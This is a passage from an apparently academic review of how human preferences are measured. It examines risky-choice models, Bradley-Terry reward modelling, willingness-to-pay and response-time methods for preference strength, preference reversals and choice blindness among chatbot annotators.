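- **Value-based** models use $V = f(x,p)$. The network sees all the payoffs and probabilities of one gamble at once and can combine them in any way, but it sees nothing of the other gamble.
- **Context-dependent** models use $P(A) = g(x_A,p_A,x_B,p_B)$. The network sees both gambles and predicts the choice directly, without giving either gamble a value.

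The first four kinds of model use the Boltzmann rule to turn values into choice probabilities. Each kind includes the ones above it as special cases. If a more flexible model better predicts problems it was not fitted to, that is therefore evidence against the restriction it removes. Peterson and colleagues fitted the models to about 9,000 problems and tested them on the remaining 1,000 or so, averaging the results over 50 runs.

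They also built a sixth model, the mixture of theories, which has two utility curves and two weighting curves. How much each curve contributes depends on both gambles. Gains and losses count equally in one utility curve, while losses count more in the other. One weighting curve leaves probabilities roughly unchanged, while the other exaggerates small ones. When one gamble is clearly better than the other, the model uses a fixed choice probability instead of the curves.

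Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, refitted the same models and reports their mean squared errors, which measure how far the predicted shares are from the real ones:

| Model | Majority choices predicted correctly (Peterson and colleagues) | Mean squared error (Seror) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% | 0.0222 |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% | 0.0206 |
| Value-based | – | 0.0192 |
| Context-dependent | 84.81% | 0.0134 |
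| Mixture of theories | 84.15% | 0.0114 |

An error of 0.0222 corresponds to missing the real share by about 15 percentage points in a typical problem, and 0.0134 to missing it by about 12.

### What the gain from context means

Prospect theory correctly predicts the majority choice in about 9 more problems per 1,000 than expected utility does. This suggests that people don't weight payoffs exactly by their stated probabilities, although the learned curve exaggerates small probabilities much less than earlier studies suggested. The value-based model's lower error suggests that people don't simply add up separately weighted payoffs either. Both results are compatible with a single scale for whole gambles, because all three models give each gamble one value.

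The largest improvement comes from giving the model both gambles as input. Peterson and colleagues conclude that the value of a gamble depends on the other gamble on offer. Their results are strong evidence against a Bradley-Terry model in which each gamble's score depends only on its own payoffs and odds.

However, that model could fail even if values are fixed. Suppose one gamble pays 20 or 22 dollars on a coin toss and another pays 19 or 21 dollars on the same toss. Almost everyone would see that the first is better. Two other gambles might differ in value by just as much but involve a difficult trade-off between risk and reward, so that only 60% of people choose the better one. A value-based model has to predict the same share for both pairs, while a context-dependent model can account for some comparisons being easier.

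Peterson and colleagues then tested which kind of context matters. They let the utility of each payoff depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, which barely helped. Letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles helped a lot, and adding the probabilities brought only a small further gain.

This result is compatible with a fixed ranking of gambles. Suppose A is worth 2 units more than B, so that people choose it 88% of the time. If a very large payoff on the screen makes smaller differences seem less important, it might halve every utility in the problem. The gap would then be 1, and people would choose A 73% of the time. A would still be the better gamble, but a learner that infers the size of the gap from the choice rate would estimate a smaller gap.

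The mixture of theories allows for larger changes. A gamble with a possible loss can have a higher value than a safe one under the curve that treats gains and losses alike, but a lower value under the curve that gives losses more weight. The model's choice of curve depends on both gambles, so changing the alternative can change the original gamble's value. The mixture predicts majority choices almost as well as the unrestricted network, so two versions of familiar theories may account for most of the context effect.

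Most of these results pool many people's choices, which can make choices look context-dependent even if each person has a fixed scale. Peterson and colleagues therefore adjusted the mixture of theories to individual participants. Its average error on choices not used to fit it was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for a standard version of prospect theory. The improvement suggests that the model captures something about individuals, but it doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the mixture of theories also has more flexible curves than that version of prospect theory.

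### Whether the online data are too noisy

Another team later compared these data with an earlier laboratory dataset, in which students at two Israeli universities faced 150 problems of the same kind. People had evidently behaved differently in the two settings. A network trained on the laboratory data had an error of 0.0053 on new laboratory problems, but 0.0277 on the online ones. Networks trained on the much larger online dataset transferred less well to the laboratory data than a random forest, a simpler machine-learning method.

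The laboratory participants and online workers differed most clearly when one gamble dominated the other, meaning that it gave at least as good a chance of reaching every sum and a better chance of reaching some. In nearly all such problems, between 84% and 100% of laboratory participants chose the dominant gamble, while the share of online workers who did so was typically between 62% and 97%. Online workers were generally closer to an even split whenever one gamble was much better, as they would be if some of them weren't paying attention.

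To test this explanation, the team took the network trained on laboratory data and added noise to its predictions. In the best fit, 28% of online workers guessed and the others chose more noisily than the students, with the log-odds of their choices multiplied by 0.62. Together, these two changes turn a 95% preference in the laboratory into about 76% online. The added noise cut the network's error on the online training problems from 0.0269 to 0.0149, closing more than half the gap to a network trained on the online data.

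Guessing can make fixed values look context-dependent. Suppose that attentive people choose A over B, and B over C, 95% of the time. If 28% of participants guess, the observed rates are both about 82%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these rates predicts that people will choose A over C 96% of the time. But the observed rate can't exceed 86%, because half of the guessers choose C. A flexible network that takes both gambles as input can learn this limit, even though nobody's values depend on the alternatives.

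The noise analysis therefore weakens the original conclusion, but it doesn't estimate how much of the context effect is real. Seror provides better evidence on this by training models on the online data and testing them, without further adjustment, on 180 laboratory problems that 686 people had faced. The models that value each gamble separately had errors of about 0.032, compared with 0.0173 for the context-dependent network. The network's advantage was larger in the laboratory than online, so it can't come only from predicting how inattentive online workers behave.

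The mixture of theories did much worse on the laboratory problems, although it had been the most accurate model online. Its fixed prediction for dominated gambles is a likely cause, since the two groups differed most on dominance. The transfer test is also a weak measure of context, because models that value gambles separately may have failed partly because training on workers' noisy choices biased their predictions toward an even split. Training both kinds of model on a large laboratory dataset would give a fairer comparison.

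### Formulas and simple rules

In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, Hong, Fan and Wang (2026) looked for simpler descriptions of the same online choices using symbolic regression, a method that searches for short mathematical formulas. Their program repeatedly altered and recombined candidate formulas and kept those that best balanced accuracy and length. They also used a language model to generate further changes.

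A formula that compares average payoffs predicted the majority choice in 77.2% of problems. The program also rediscovered a version of prospect theory, a short formula that reached 82.4%, about the same as the neural network's 82.33%. This version doesn't quite value both gambles on a single scale, because its curves for gamble A can differ from its curves for gamble B.

The formula with the lowest error depends more directly on the comparison between the gambles. It uses one pair of curves to measure A's advantage over B and another pair to measure B's advantage over A. This reduced the mean squared error in predicting how many people would choose each gamble from 0.0200 to 0.0190. But the formula was worse at predicting which gamble most people would choose, and was right only 81.1% of the time. A developer who wants to know what most people prefer could reasonably choose the simpler formula.

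Seror does without values altogether. His model has twelve rules, such as choosing the gamble with the better worst payoff or the higher most likely payoff. Each rule picks a gamble or gives no answer, and the predicted share for A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sum_f w_f(A,B)\,R_f(A,B),$$

where $R_f$ is 1 if rule $f$ picks A and 0 if it picks B. The weights $w_f$ add up to 1 across the rules that give an answer, and they depend on features of the problem, such as how much the average payoffs differ.

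This model has an error of 0.0117, almost as low as the mixture of theories, and it did better than the context-dependent network on the laboratory problems. So a model can predict choices accurately without assuming that a gamble's value shifts with the alternatives. People could instead be switching between simple ways of comparing gambles. But the model puts 54% of its weight on two rules that ignore the payoffs, "always choose left" and "always choose right". Seror interprets this weight mainly as inattention but accepts that some of it may absorb prediction errors. The data are also pooled, so they can't show whether individuals switch rules or different people use different ones.

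In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) measures how few rules could account for an individual's choices. He lists the rules that fit each choice, then assigns one of them to it so that as few rules as possible account for most of the choices. The index is 1 if a single rule accounts for every choice and lower if the choices need many rules. Since either "always left" or "always right" fits any single choice, those two rules alone give an average index of about 0.52.

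Among the 686 people in the laboratory dataset, the average index was only 0.028 above the level that these two rules guarantee. The most useful of the other rules, choosing the gamble favoured by the largest contrast in payoffs, preserved about 40% of this excess. Adding a rule that picks the gamble whose most likely payoff is higher raised the figure to 71%, and adding one that minimises the worst possible regret raised it to 82%. The contrast and regret rules both compare payoffs across the two gambles, as a context-dependent account would predict.

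An excess of 0.028 is small, but conventional theories don't easily explain it. The excess was larger than a standard version of prospect theory would produce for 61.5% of these people, but that figure fell to 23% when Seror also accounted for chance differences in the problems each person faced. In the smaller laboratory dataset of 150 problems, the average excess was only 0.006. The evidence that individuals rely on a few comparison rules is therefore suggestive at best.

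### From gambles to other preferences

Gambles over money are a favourable test for a model that puts every option on a single scale. Researchers can assume that everyone prefers more money to less, and all the payoffs are in the same currency. If a model with one score per option plus logistic noise fails on gambles, there is little reason to expect it to work when people choose between jobs or friendships. But a model that works for gambles might still fail for those choices, because gambles don't test trade-offs such as salary against free time.

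The large gamble dataset also can't test decoys or compromises, because every problem has only two options. Participants whose chosen machine lost money received no bonus but didn't have to pay anything, so the extra weight on losses in the mixture of theories may differ from the weight people would give to losing their own savings.

The way gambles appear on the screen may also encourage context effects. Participants see exact payoffs and odds side by side, like the prices and quality ratings in the original decoy experiment. Decoys often have no effect when people taste a drink or look at a photograph, so context may matter less in those choices than in choices between gambles.

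Real decisions rarely come with a list of outcomes and probabilities. In the main experiment by Hong and colleagues, 2,640 people acted as suppliers who could promote a product to one of two customers. For example, a promotion might raise one customer's chance of buying from 10% to 11%, or the other's from 5% to 10%. Half of the participants also saw the resulting chances of making no sales, one sale or two. The rule of promoting to whichever customer would then be more likely to buy predicted 88% of majority choices among people who saw only the basic information, but 72% among those who also saw the full odds. Both groups had the same options, so a model fitted to fully described gambles can misjudge how people choose when they have to work out the odds.

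## Whether behaviour reveals how strongly people prefer

Even if the value a person places on each option doesn't depend on the alternatives, her choices may not show how far apart those values are. When a traveller chooses Cardiff over Bangkok, we learn which city she prefers but not by how much. If she makes the choice many times, the Bradley-Terry model converts how often she picks each city into a gap between two scores. That gap measures the strength of her preference only if choices are equally noisy for every pair of options.

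Let $\tau$ be the scale of the noise for a particular pair, so that

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x) - u(y))/\tau}}.$$

With a utility gap of 1 and a noise scale $\tau$ of 1, a person chooses the option with higher utility 73% of the time. A gap of 2 with a noise scale of 2 also gives 73%, because only the ratio matters. Suppose the traveller chooses Cardiff over Bangkok 73% of the time, and one job offer over another 73% of the time. She may care twice as much about the jobs but find them twice as hard to compare. Bradley-Terry assumes that $\tau$ is 1 for every pair, so its estimate of the gap is 1 in both cases. Asking her the same two questions more often won't reveal any mistake in that assumption.

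Choice shares are also a poor measure of how strongly people prefer an option once almost everyone agrees. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Annotators would choose the corrected answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so Bradley-Terry would treat the two corrections as about equally important.

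Most pairs of answers appear only once in the data used to train reward models, so the share of annotators who prefer each answer usually can't be measured. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that an unconstrained model could keep improving its fit to such data by pushing the gaps between scores towards infinity. In practice the neural network gives similar answers similar scores, which keeps the gaps finite. Their size therefore depends partly on the network, not only on the annotators.

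### A frequent slight gain and a rare large loss

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a new version of a chatbot. In 99 of every 100 conversations, the new answer is slightly better worded, which makes it 1 unit better than the old one. In the other conversation, it gives dangerous medical advice, which makes the answer $L$ units worse. The average change in value is $(99 - L)/100$, so the developer should release the new version if $L$ is 50 but not if it is 500. Annotators who compare the old and new answers report 99 wins and one loss in both cases.

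Repeating the comparisons doesn't solve the problem. Suppose annotators choose the better wording 95% of the time and reject the dangerous advice 99.9% of the time. The log-odds are 2.9 and 6.9, so under Bradley-Terry the harm comes out only 2.3 times as large as the slight improvement, and the developer releases the new version. The harm would come out 99 times as large only if annotators chose the dangerous answer less than once in $10^{126}$ comparisons.

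Whitfill and Slocum prove an impossibility theorem about this problem. They assume that the developer's preferences over whole models satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that the data record only which of two answers to a prompt is better. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can use the data to pick the best available model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

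The proof needs only two models and two prompts, with each model better on a different prompt. Two developers disagree about which prompt matters more, but they agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they produce identical data. The algorithm must therefore recommend the same model to both, which is wrong for one of them.

The theorem is correct, but it proves less than the claim that ordinal data are insufficient. Asking people which whole model they prefer also produces ordinal data, and those data would be sufficient. Choices between lotteries, which von Neumann and Morgenstern used to derive distances, might also be sufficient. The practical difficulty is time, since Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two chatbots. The theorem also requires an algorithm to succeed for every possible preference, so an algorithm that fails this test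 could still choose well in most cases.

Training does involve such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average fit improved, but the fit to 27% of the comparisons got worse. The algorithm had no information about which comparisons mattered most.

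### Ways of asking about strength

The developer could ask an annotator what chance of dangerous advice she would accept in return for slightly better wording the rest of the time. If she is indifferent at 1%, then $0.01L = 0.99$ and $L$ is 99. This assumes that she weighs outcomes by their stated probabilities. If she treats a 1% chance as though it were 5%, and 99% as 95%, then $L$ is only 19. A strong dislike of risk could also make the harm look larger than it is. Her answers may also depend on which lotteries the developer offers, as the dispute over the common-ratio effect showed.

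An observer could also ask the traveller to compare differences. She might say that going from Amsterdam to Bangkok is a bigger improvement than going from Bangkok to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must lie above 0.5, but it could be at 0.6 or 0.9. Comparisons with more cities would narrow the range. In 1955 Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet set out conditions under which such judgments determine a utility scale, apart from its zero and unit. The judgments have to be consistent, so that two larger steps add up to more than two smaller ones. The judgments are also reports rather than choices, and the scale they produce may differ from the one that guides her choices between lotteries.

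Ratings are quicker, but the numbers may have no fixed meaning. A response rated 5 out of 5 need not be five times as good as one rated 1, and two annotators may use the same scale differently. A scale with a maximum also limits how much a rare harm can count. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "far better" as 4, the new chatbot gains 0.95 per conversation on average, however dangerous its medical advice is.

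Money has no highest grade. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for the most they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They then fitted a reward function $r$ by minimising

$$\sum_i \big[r(y_i') - r(y_i) - w_i\big]^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the amount the labeller would pay to move from answer $y_i$ to $y_i'$. With enough accurate data, this recovers the developer's best model, provided that utility is linear in money. That assumption is doubtful for large sums, because losing a tenth euro is usually easier than losing a ten-thousandth. A labeller may also put a low price on dangerous advice that somebody else would receive.

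### Testing willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 judgments from five labellers, who said that naming an amount added about 6–10% to the time each comparison took. Nobody paid the amounts they named, and some judgments used a reference improvement instead of money as the unit. One labeller valued a full answer about data structures at 6.34 over a reply containing only an error message. A more formal explanation of the nuclear family was worth just 0.13. On a small set of shared questions, labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

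A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on comparisons. The amounts are therefore not pure noise, though training on amounts gave the first model an obvious advantage in predicting them. Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise in repeated choices between the same two answers, but it does not specify how gaps vary from one pair of answers to another. Whitfill and Slocum's further objection, that Bradley-Terry implies a logistic distribution of amounts while the real distribution is more peaked, therefore fails.

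Their most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. DPO selected the preferred model in 83% of 401 cases, and a version that used the amounts did so in 90%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, DPO was right 33% of the time and the other version 92%. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information about trade-offs that comparisons lack. However, labellers who had just priced the answers may have chosen between the models by adding up their own prices. Whitfill and Slocum had also piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

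In a simulation where a reward model supplied exact strengths, the version that used them achieved 50% higher average reward than DPO. The gains were smaller with real amounts:

| Measure | DPO | With amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred answer, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred answer, where the difference was mainly style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

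We would expect this pattern if training led to more important improvements in place of some stylistic ones. But the unweighted score of the version with amounts ranged from 34% to 65%, depending on a setting that controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. A difference of a few points at one setting is therefore weak evidence.

### What response times add

An ordinalist in Pareto's tradition can object that lotteries, ratings and prices measure different things, none of which is strength of preference. The best reply is that some independent measures agree. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee estimated people's utilities from bets that those people accepted about half the time. On other bets, people chose the option with the higher estimated utility more often when the gap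 between the options' utilities was larger. Later studies found that people also decide faster when the estimated gap is larger. This suggests that the same quantity affects which lotteries people accept, how often they choose one option over another and how quickly they decide, at least for similar decisions.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer use this link to recover preferences without knowing the shape of the noise. Their theorem is the basis of the response-time test for cycles. That test defines a person's preference as the average of a utility difference that varies between occasions. Choice shares alone don't reveal that average. If someone chooses $x$ 60% of the time, when its utility is higher by 1 on average, and $y$ 40% of the time, when its utility is higher by 2 on average, her average utility difference is $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$, so she prefers $y$.

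The theorem's condition for a preference for $x$ is that $x$ is ahead at some deadlines and behind at none. If she chooses the two options equally often, this means her choices of $y$ must be at least as slow as her choices of $x$ at every deadline. If she chooses $x$ 75% of the time, her choices of $y$ can be faster, as long as the share of them made by any deadline is at most three times the share of her $x$ choices made by then.

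Another example in *Time Will Tell* shows why comparing average utilities requires a scale. A person chooses between one euro for certain and a 5% chance of 20 euros. Her utility for $m$ euros is $m^\alpha$, and $\alpha$ varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4. She takes the certain euro 60% of the time, but the lottery's average utility is higher by about 0.05. This result assumes that one euro has a utility of 1 for every $\alpha$. If 20 euros has a utility of 1 for every $\alpha$ instead, the certain euro's average utility is higher by about 0.05.

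Her choices are the same on both scales, but her response times would differ. On the first scale, the largest differences favour the lottery, so her fastest choices are for it and the condition fails in both directions. On the second, her fastest choices are for the certain euro and, by the theorem, her behaviour reveals a preference for it.

If we further assume that the noise for each pair is symmetric, response times can also rank the strengths of different preferences. Suppose the difference between $x$ and $y$ averages $v$ in favour of $x$. The person chooses $y$ when the difference falls below zero, which is more than $v$ below its average. By symmetry, the difference exceeds $2v$ equally often, and she then makes her fastest choices of $x$. If $p$ is how often she chooses $x$ over $y$, these fastest choices make up a share $(1-p)/p$ of all her choices of $x$. The response time within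 which she makes that share of her choices of $x$ is therefore the time she takes when the difference is exactly $2v$.

Response times can separate the two 73% preferences. In both cases $(1-p)/p$ is about 0.37, so the learner looks at the response time within which the traveller makes 37% of her choices of the favoured option. If a difference of $d$ takes her $8/d$ seconds, that time is 4 seconds for the gap of 1 and 2 seconds for the gap of 2. A learner that doesn't know the formula $8/d$ can still tell that the second preference is stronger, but not that it is twice as strong.

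The comparison would fail if she took longer over job offers for other reasons, such as having more to read. Similarly, an annotator might spot a spelling error in a second but need several minutes to discover that medical advice is dangerous. A learner that treated faster judgments as stronger preferences would infer that the annotator cares more about the spelling.

### Evidence that builds up over time

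To turn times into distances, researchers often use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. Noisy evidence builds up at an average rate equal to the utility gap $v$, and the person decides when the total reaches $a$ in favour of one option or the other. A larger $a$ means that she is more cautious. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use two standard results of this model:

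$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a \tanh(av)}{v}.$$

With $a = 1$, they give:

| Gap | Choices of the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

A learner that looks only at how often people choose each option would need hundreds of choices to reliably tell a reward gap of 2 from a gap of 4, but the average decision time falls by almost half between the two. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear reward functions, the error of a learner that uses only choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method, which also uses decision times, grows much more slowly.

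The two formulas also imply that $v/a$ equals the average choice, counted as +1 or −1, divided by the average time, so the learner needs to know how cautious the person is to infer the gap. Someone with a gap of 2 and a caution of 0.5 chooses the better option 88% of the time, like the person in the first row, but takes only 0.19 units of time. A learner that assumes a caution of 1 would infer a gap of 4 from this ratio.

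This matters most when developers pool anonymous choices. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A by 1, and 40% prefer answer B by 3. On average, people prefer B by 0.6, but with a caution of 1, A gets 53% of the choices. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers can use response times to recover the average preference even if each person answers only once. In this example, B's supporters decide more than twice as fast as A's, so the method gives their choices more weight.

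Their method assumes everyone is equally cautious and estimates that caution from how rare the very fastest answers are. This assumption plays the same role as equal noise in Bradley-Terry. If B's supporters are less careful, their faster answers make the method overestimate how strongly they prefer B. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses response times, to adapt a model to new kinds of people, and makes the same assumption about caution.

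### Learning from the order of response times

ResponseRank avoids estimating caution by using only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons. For example, it might group comparisons by annotator, so that it never compares a fast worker's times with a slow worker's. It then ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and treats faster choices as stronger preferences.

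If $s_j$ is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one in the $j$-th fastest comparison, training raises the probability of the observed ranking:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{s_i}}.$$

The 1 represents an imaginary comparison with a strength of zero, which always comes last. It pushes the model to give chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones. When a group has only one comparison, the formula becomes Bradley-Terry.

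Suppose an annotator makes one choice in 2 seconds and another in 6. If the model assigns a gap of 2 to the fast choice and 1 to the slow one, the ranking has a probability of 49%, compared with 22% if the gaps are reversed. Both assignments fit equally well under Bradley-Terry, which uses only the direction of each choice.

### Simulated and human response times

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated choices with known utilities, giving each group its own random speed. ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's performance with 61–83% of the data. Its advantage was larger when response times followed the utility gaps exactly, where it predicted 82.1% of new choices and Bradley-Terry predicted 77.7%, than when a drift-diffusion model generated both choices and times, where the scores were 77.7% and 76.3%. Ranking all the times together, despite the groups' different speeds,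 gave worse results than Bradley-Terry.

The method did not work with human response times. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot answers, with four annotations for each pair. They trained reward models on one annotation per pair and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with different questions:

| Training method | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
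| Bradley-Terry | 52.6 |
| ResponseRank with response times | 47.2 |
| ResponseRank with random rankings | 47.7 |
| ResponseRank with stated strength | 53.2 |
| ResponseRank with annotator agreement | 55.6 |

Kaufmann and colleagues found that response times were no more useful than random rankings, even when they grouped comparisons by annotator and text length. This is probably partly because the recorded times included other tasks, such as rating each answer's truthfulness and writing a justification. These times are therefore a poor measure of preference strength, but a dataset that timed only the choice might give better results.

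Echenique and colleagues got more encouraging results when they also tested their method on simpler human choices, between payments at different dates. It performed as well as a version that was given how cautious people were, while a method that used only choices had a bias that more data did not remove. But choosing between two payments takes much less reading than choosing between two chatbot answers, and the test did not check whether everyone is equally cautious.

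Using annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" improved the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points over Bradley-Terry, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3 points, and matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes four annotations per pair, so matching that score took almost three times as many annotations. Agreement is also an indirect measure of strength, because all four annotators might choose the answer without a spelling error even if none of them cares much about spelling.

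## Whether preferences exist before people are asked

Asking a labeller what she would pay for a better answer assumes that she already has a preference and only needs to report it. Many psychologists think that people often form a preference only when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. If they are right, two ways of asking can produce two different preferences, neither of which existed beforehand. This could happen even if her deeper values stayed the same, because she may never have applied them to these options. If she already had a preference, one way of asking may just measure it better than the other.

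### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested whether choices and prices reveal the same preference. They paired bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average payoff of $3.94.

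Students first chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. They then saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. In two experiments this was the lowest price at which they would sell the bet, and in the other it was the most they would pay for it. If one ranking produced both answers, a student who chose the safe bet would also give it the higher price. Many did the opposite:

| | Selling, imaginary money | Buying, imaginary money | Selling, real money |
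|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Share of safe choices that prices reversed | 83% | 51% | 56% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed their preference every time they chose the safe bet. Indifference alone doesn't explain the reversals. On a scale from 1 (slight preference) to 4 (very strong preference), students rated their choices of the safe bet at 3.10 on average when they later reversed them and 3.06 when they didn't.

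Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether random errors could explain the pattern. Suppose the safe bet is truly better for a share $p$ of students, and that students make errors at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let $a$ be the share of answers that favour the safe bet in both tasks and $d$ the share that favour the long shot in both. Let $b$ and $c$ be the shares for the two kinds of reversal. Then

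$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}.$$

The left side can't exceed 0.25, but the right side is about 0.29 in the first experiment and above 0.25 in the other two. At $p = \tfrac12$, where the two sides are closest, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, and they clearly weren't.

This rules out errors that are equally likely in both directions, but other kinds of error might explain the reversals. Hardly anyone would ask much more than 4 dollars for the safe bet, whereas careless prices for the long shot can go up to 16. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, found fewer reversals when people valued bets by naming a probability instead of a sum of money. So the units of the answer matter, which we would not expect if people were simply reporting a stored value.

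Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for the odds and possible losses. They adjust too little, which hardly affects the price of the safe bet but makes the price of the long shot too high. In the first experiment, selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets' average payoffs. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, because people can compare the odds directly.

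In the second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, choices and prices each missed something that affected the other. This is evidence against treating choices as the real preference and prices as a distortion of it. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when the safe bet did. The size of the losses made no difference to which bet they priced higher. The ratio between the two prizes affected prices but not choices. A learner that used only the choices would infer that these students cared about losses but not about how large the bigger prize was.

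In the third experiment, students made each choice and named each price three times, then played the bets for money. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of their interview with one of these students. He chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points and the safe bet at 400 each time. At his final prices, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy the safe bet back for 400. He would again own neither bet, but would have lost 150 points.

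This is a money pump, and the experimenters described it to students who would not otherwise change their answers. Of the 11 students they interviewed, 6 changed an answer after a little persuasion, 3 more did so after hearing about the money pump, and 2 insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt. So some people may have stable preferences that form a cycle. But another student said he valued the long shot differently when he saw it alone because he was no longer comparing it with anything, which sounds more like forming a value when asked.

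### Discovering a preference through experience

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott changed the experimental method in several ways to try to eliminate preference reversals, but the reversals persisted. Plott still didn't give up on stable preferences. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, he accepted that the theory of rational choice can fail direct tests but argued that no alternative accomplishes as much.

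*Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent preferences but may not act on them in an unfamiliar task. With enough practice, feedback and incentive, they come to make considered choices that reflect those preferences. If a student who has never priced a bet starts from the prize amount because she doesn't yet know how to price one, her first answer is poor evidence of what she wants.

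The best evidence for this comes from auctions. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1993), people priced bets in a second-price auction, where the winner trades at the runner-up's price, so bidders have no reason to misstate a bet's value. After five rounds, their bids generally matched their choices, and the predicted reversals were no more common than the opposite kind. Other participants priced the bets alone, against a random offer. Their results were similar to the auction's in the first round but different by the fifth, so repetition alone was not enough.

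Lichtenstein and Slovic also found preference reversals among experienced gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that these gamblers may have lacked the relevant experience, since casinos don't ask customers to name a selling price for a bet. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender can always say that people who still reverse their preferences need more practice.

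People can also become consistent without discovering a preference they already had. Bidders in repeated auctions see market prices, and some economists have suggested that they adjust their valuations towards those prices. Braga and colleagues tested for this effect and found no significant evidence of it. In other experiments, researchers used money pumps to take money from people whose stated prices contradicted their choices. These people could have learned that inconsistency lost them money and changed whichever answer was easier to change.

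An experimenter could separate discovery from these explanations by giving two groups the same bets but showing them different market prices. If people discover preferences they already had, both groups should end up with similar valuations. Valuations that differed in line with the prices would suggest the market had helped create them.

Even if Plott's hypothesis is right, developers who train chatbots on human comparisons have little reason to assume that those comparisons reflect considered preferences. An annotator usually judges a pair of answers once and never finds out how acting on either would have turned out, so she gets little of the feedback that is supposed to bring such preferences out.

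### Choice blindness among annotators

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested annotators with a method that psychologists first used on choices between faces. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After half of the comparisons, they had to explain their choice on a page that showed only one response, normally the one they had selected. On four of these pages, the software secretly showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as their selection.

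Fifty participants each had four of their chosen responses swapped for different ones. They reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported, and 39 participants reported none. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swapped choice "choice blindness".

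Wu argues that annotators' preferences are partly created by how developers ask for them, and that developers are wrong to assume these preferences reflect stable internal states. But Wu swapped the responses after participants had chosen between them, so participants who didn't object to the swap may still have had good reasons for their original choices. They had read 20 pairs of unfamiliar texts and may have forgotten which response they chose. Others may have noticed the swap but been too polite to mention it, and the page asked them to write something whether or not they recognised the response.

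Their explanations offer some evidence about what they remembered:

| What the explanation contained | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| A report that the response was the wrong one | 9% |
| Details from the response they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Details from the response on the page | 21% |
| Only general praise | 35.5% |

Explanations that drew on details of the chosen response must have come from memory, because that response was no longer on the screen. They outnumbered explanations that drew on the swapped text by 69 to 42. Many participants apparently either remembered why they had chosen a response and didn't read the new one carefully, or noticed the change without mentioning it. Some participants who had reported no swaps at the time described them in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models sorted most of the explanations into categories, so the exact shares are less certain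 than the main result.

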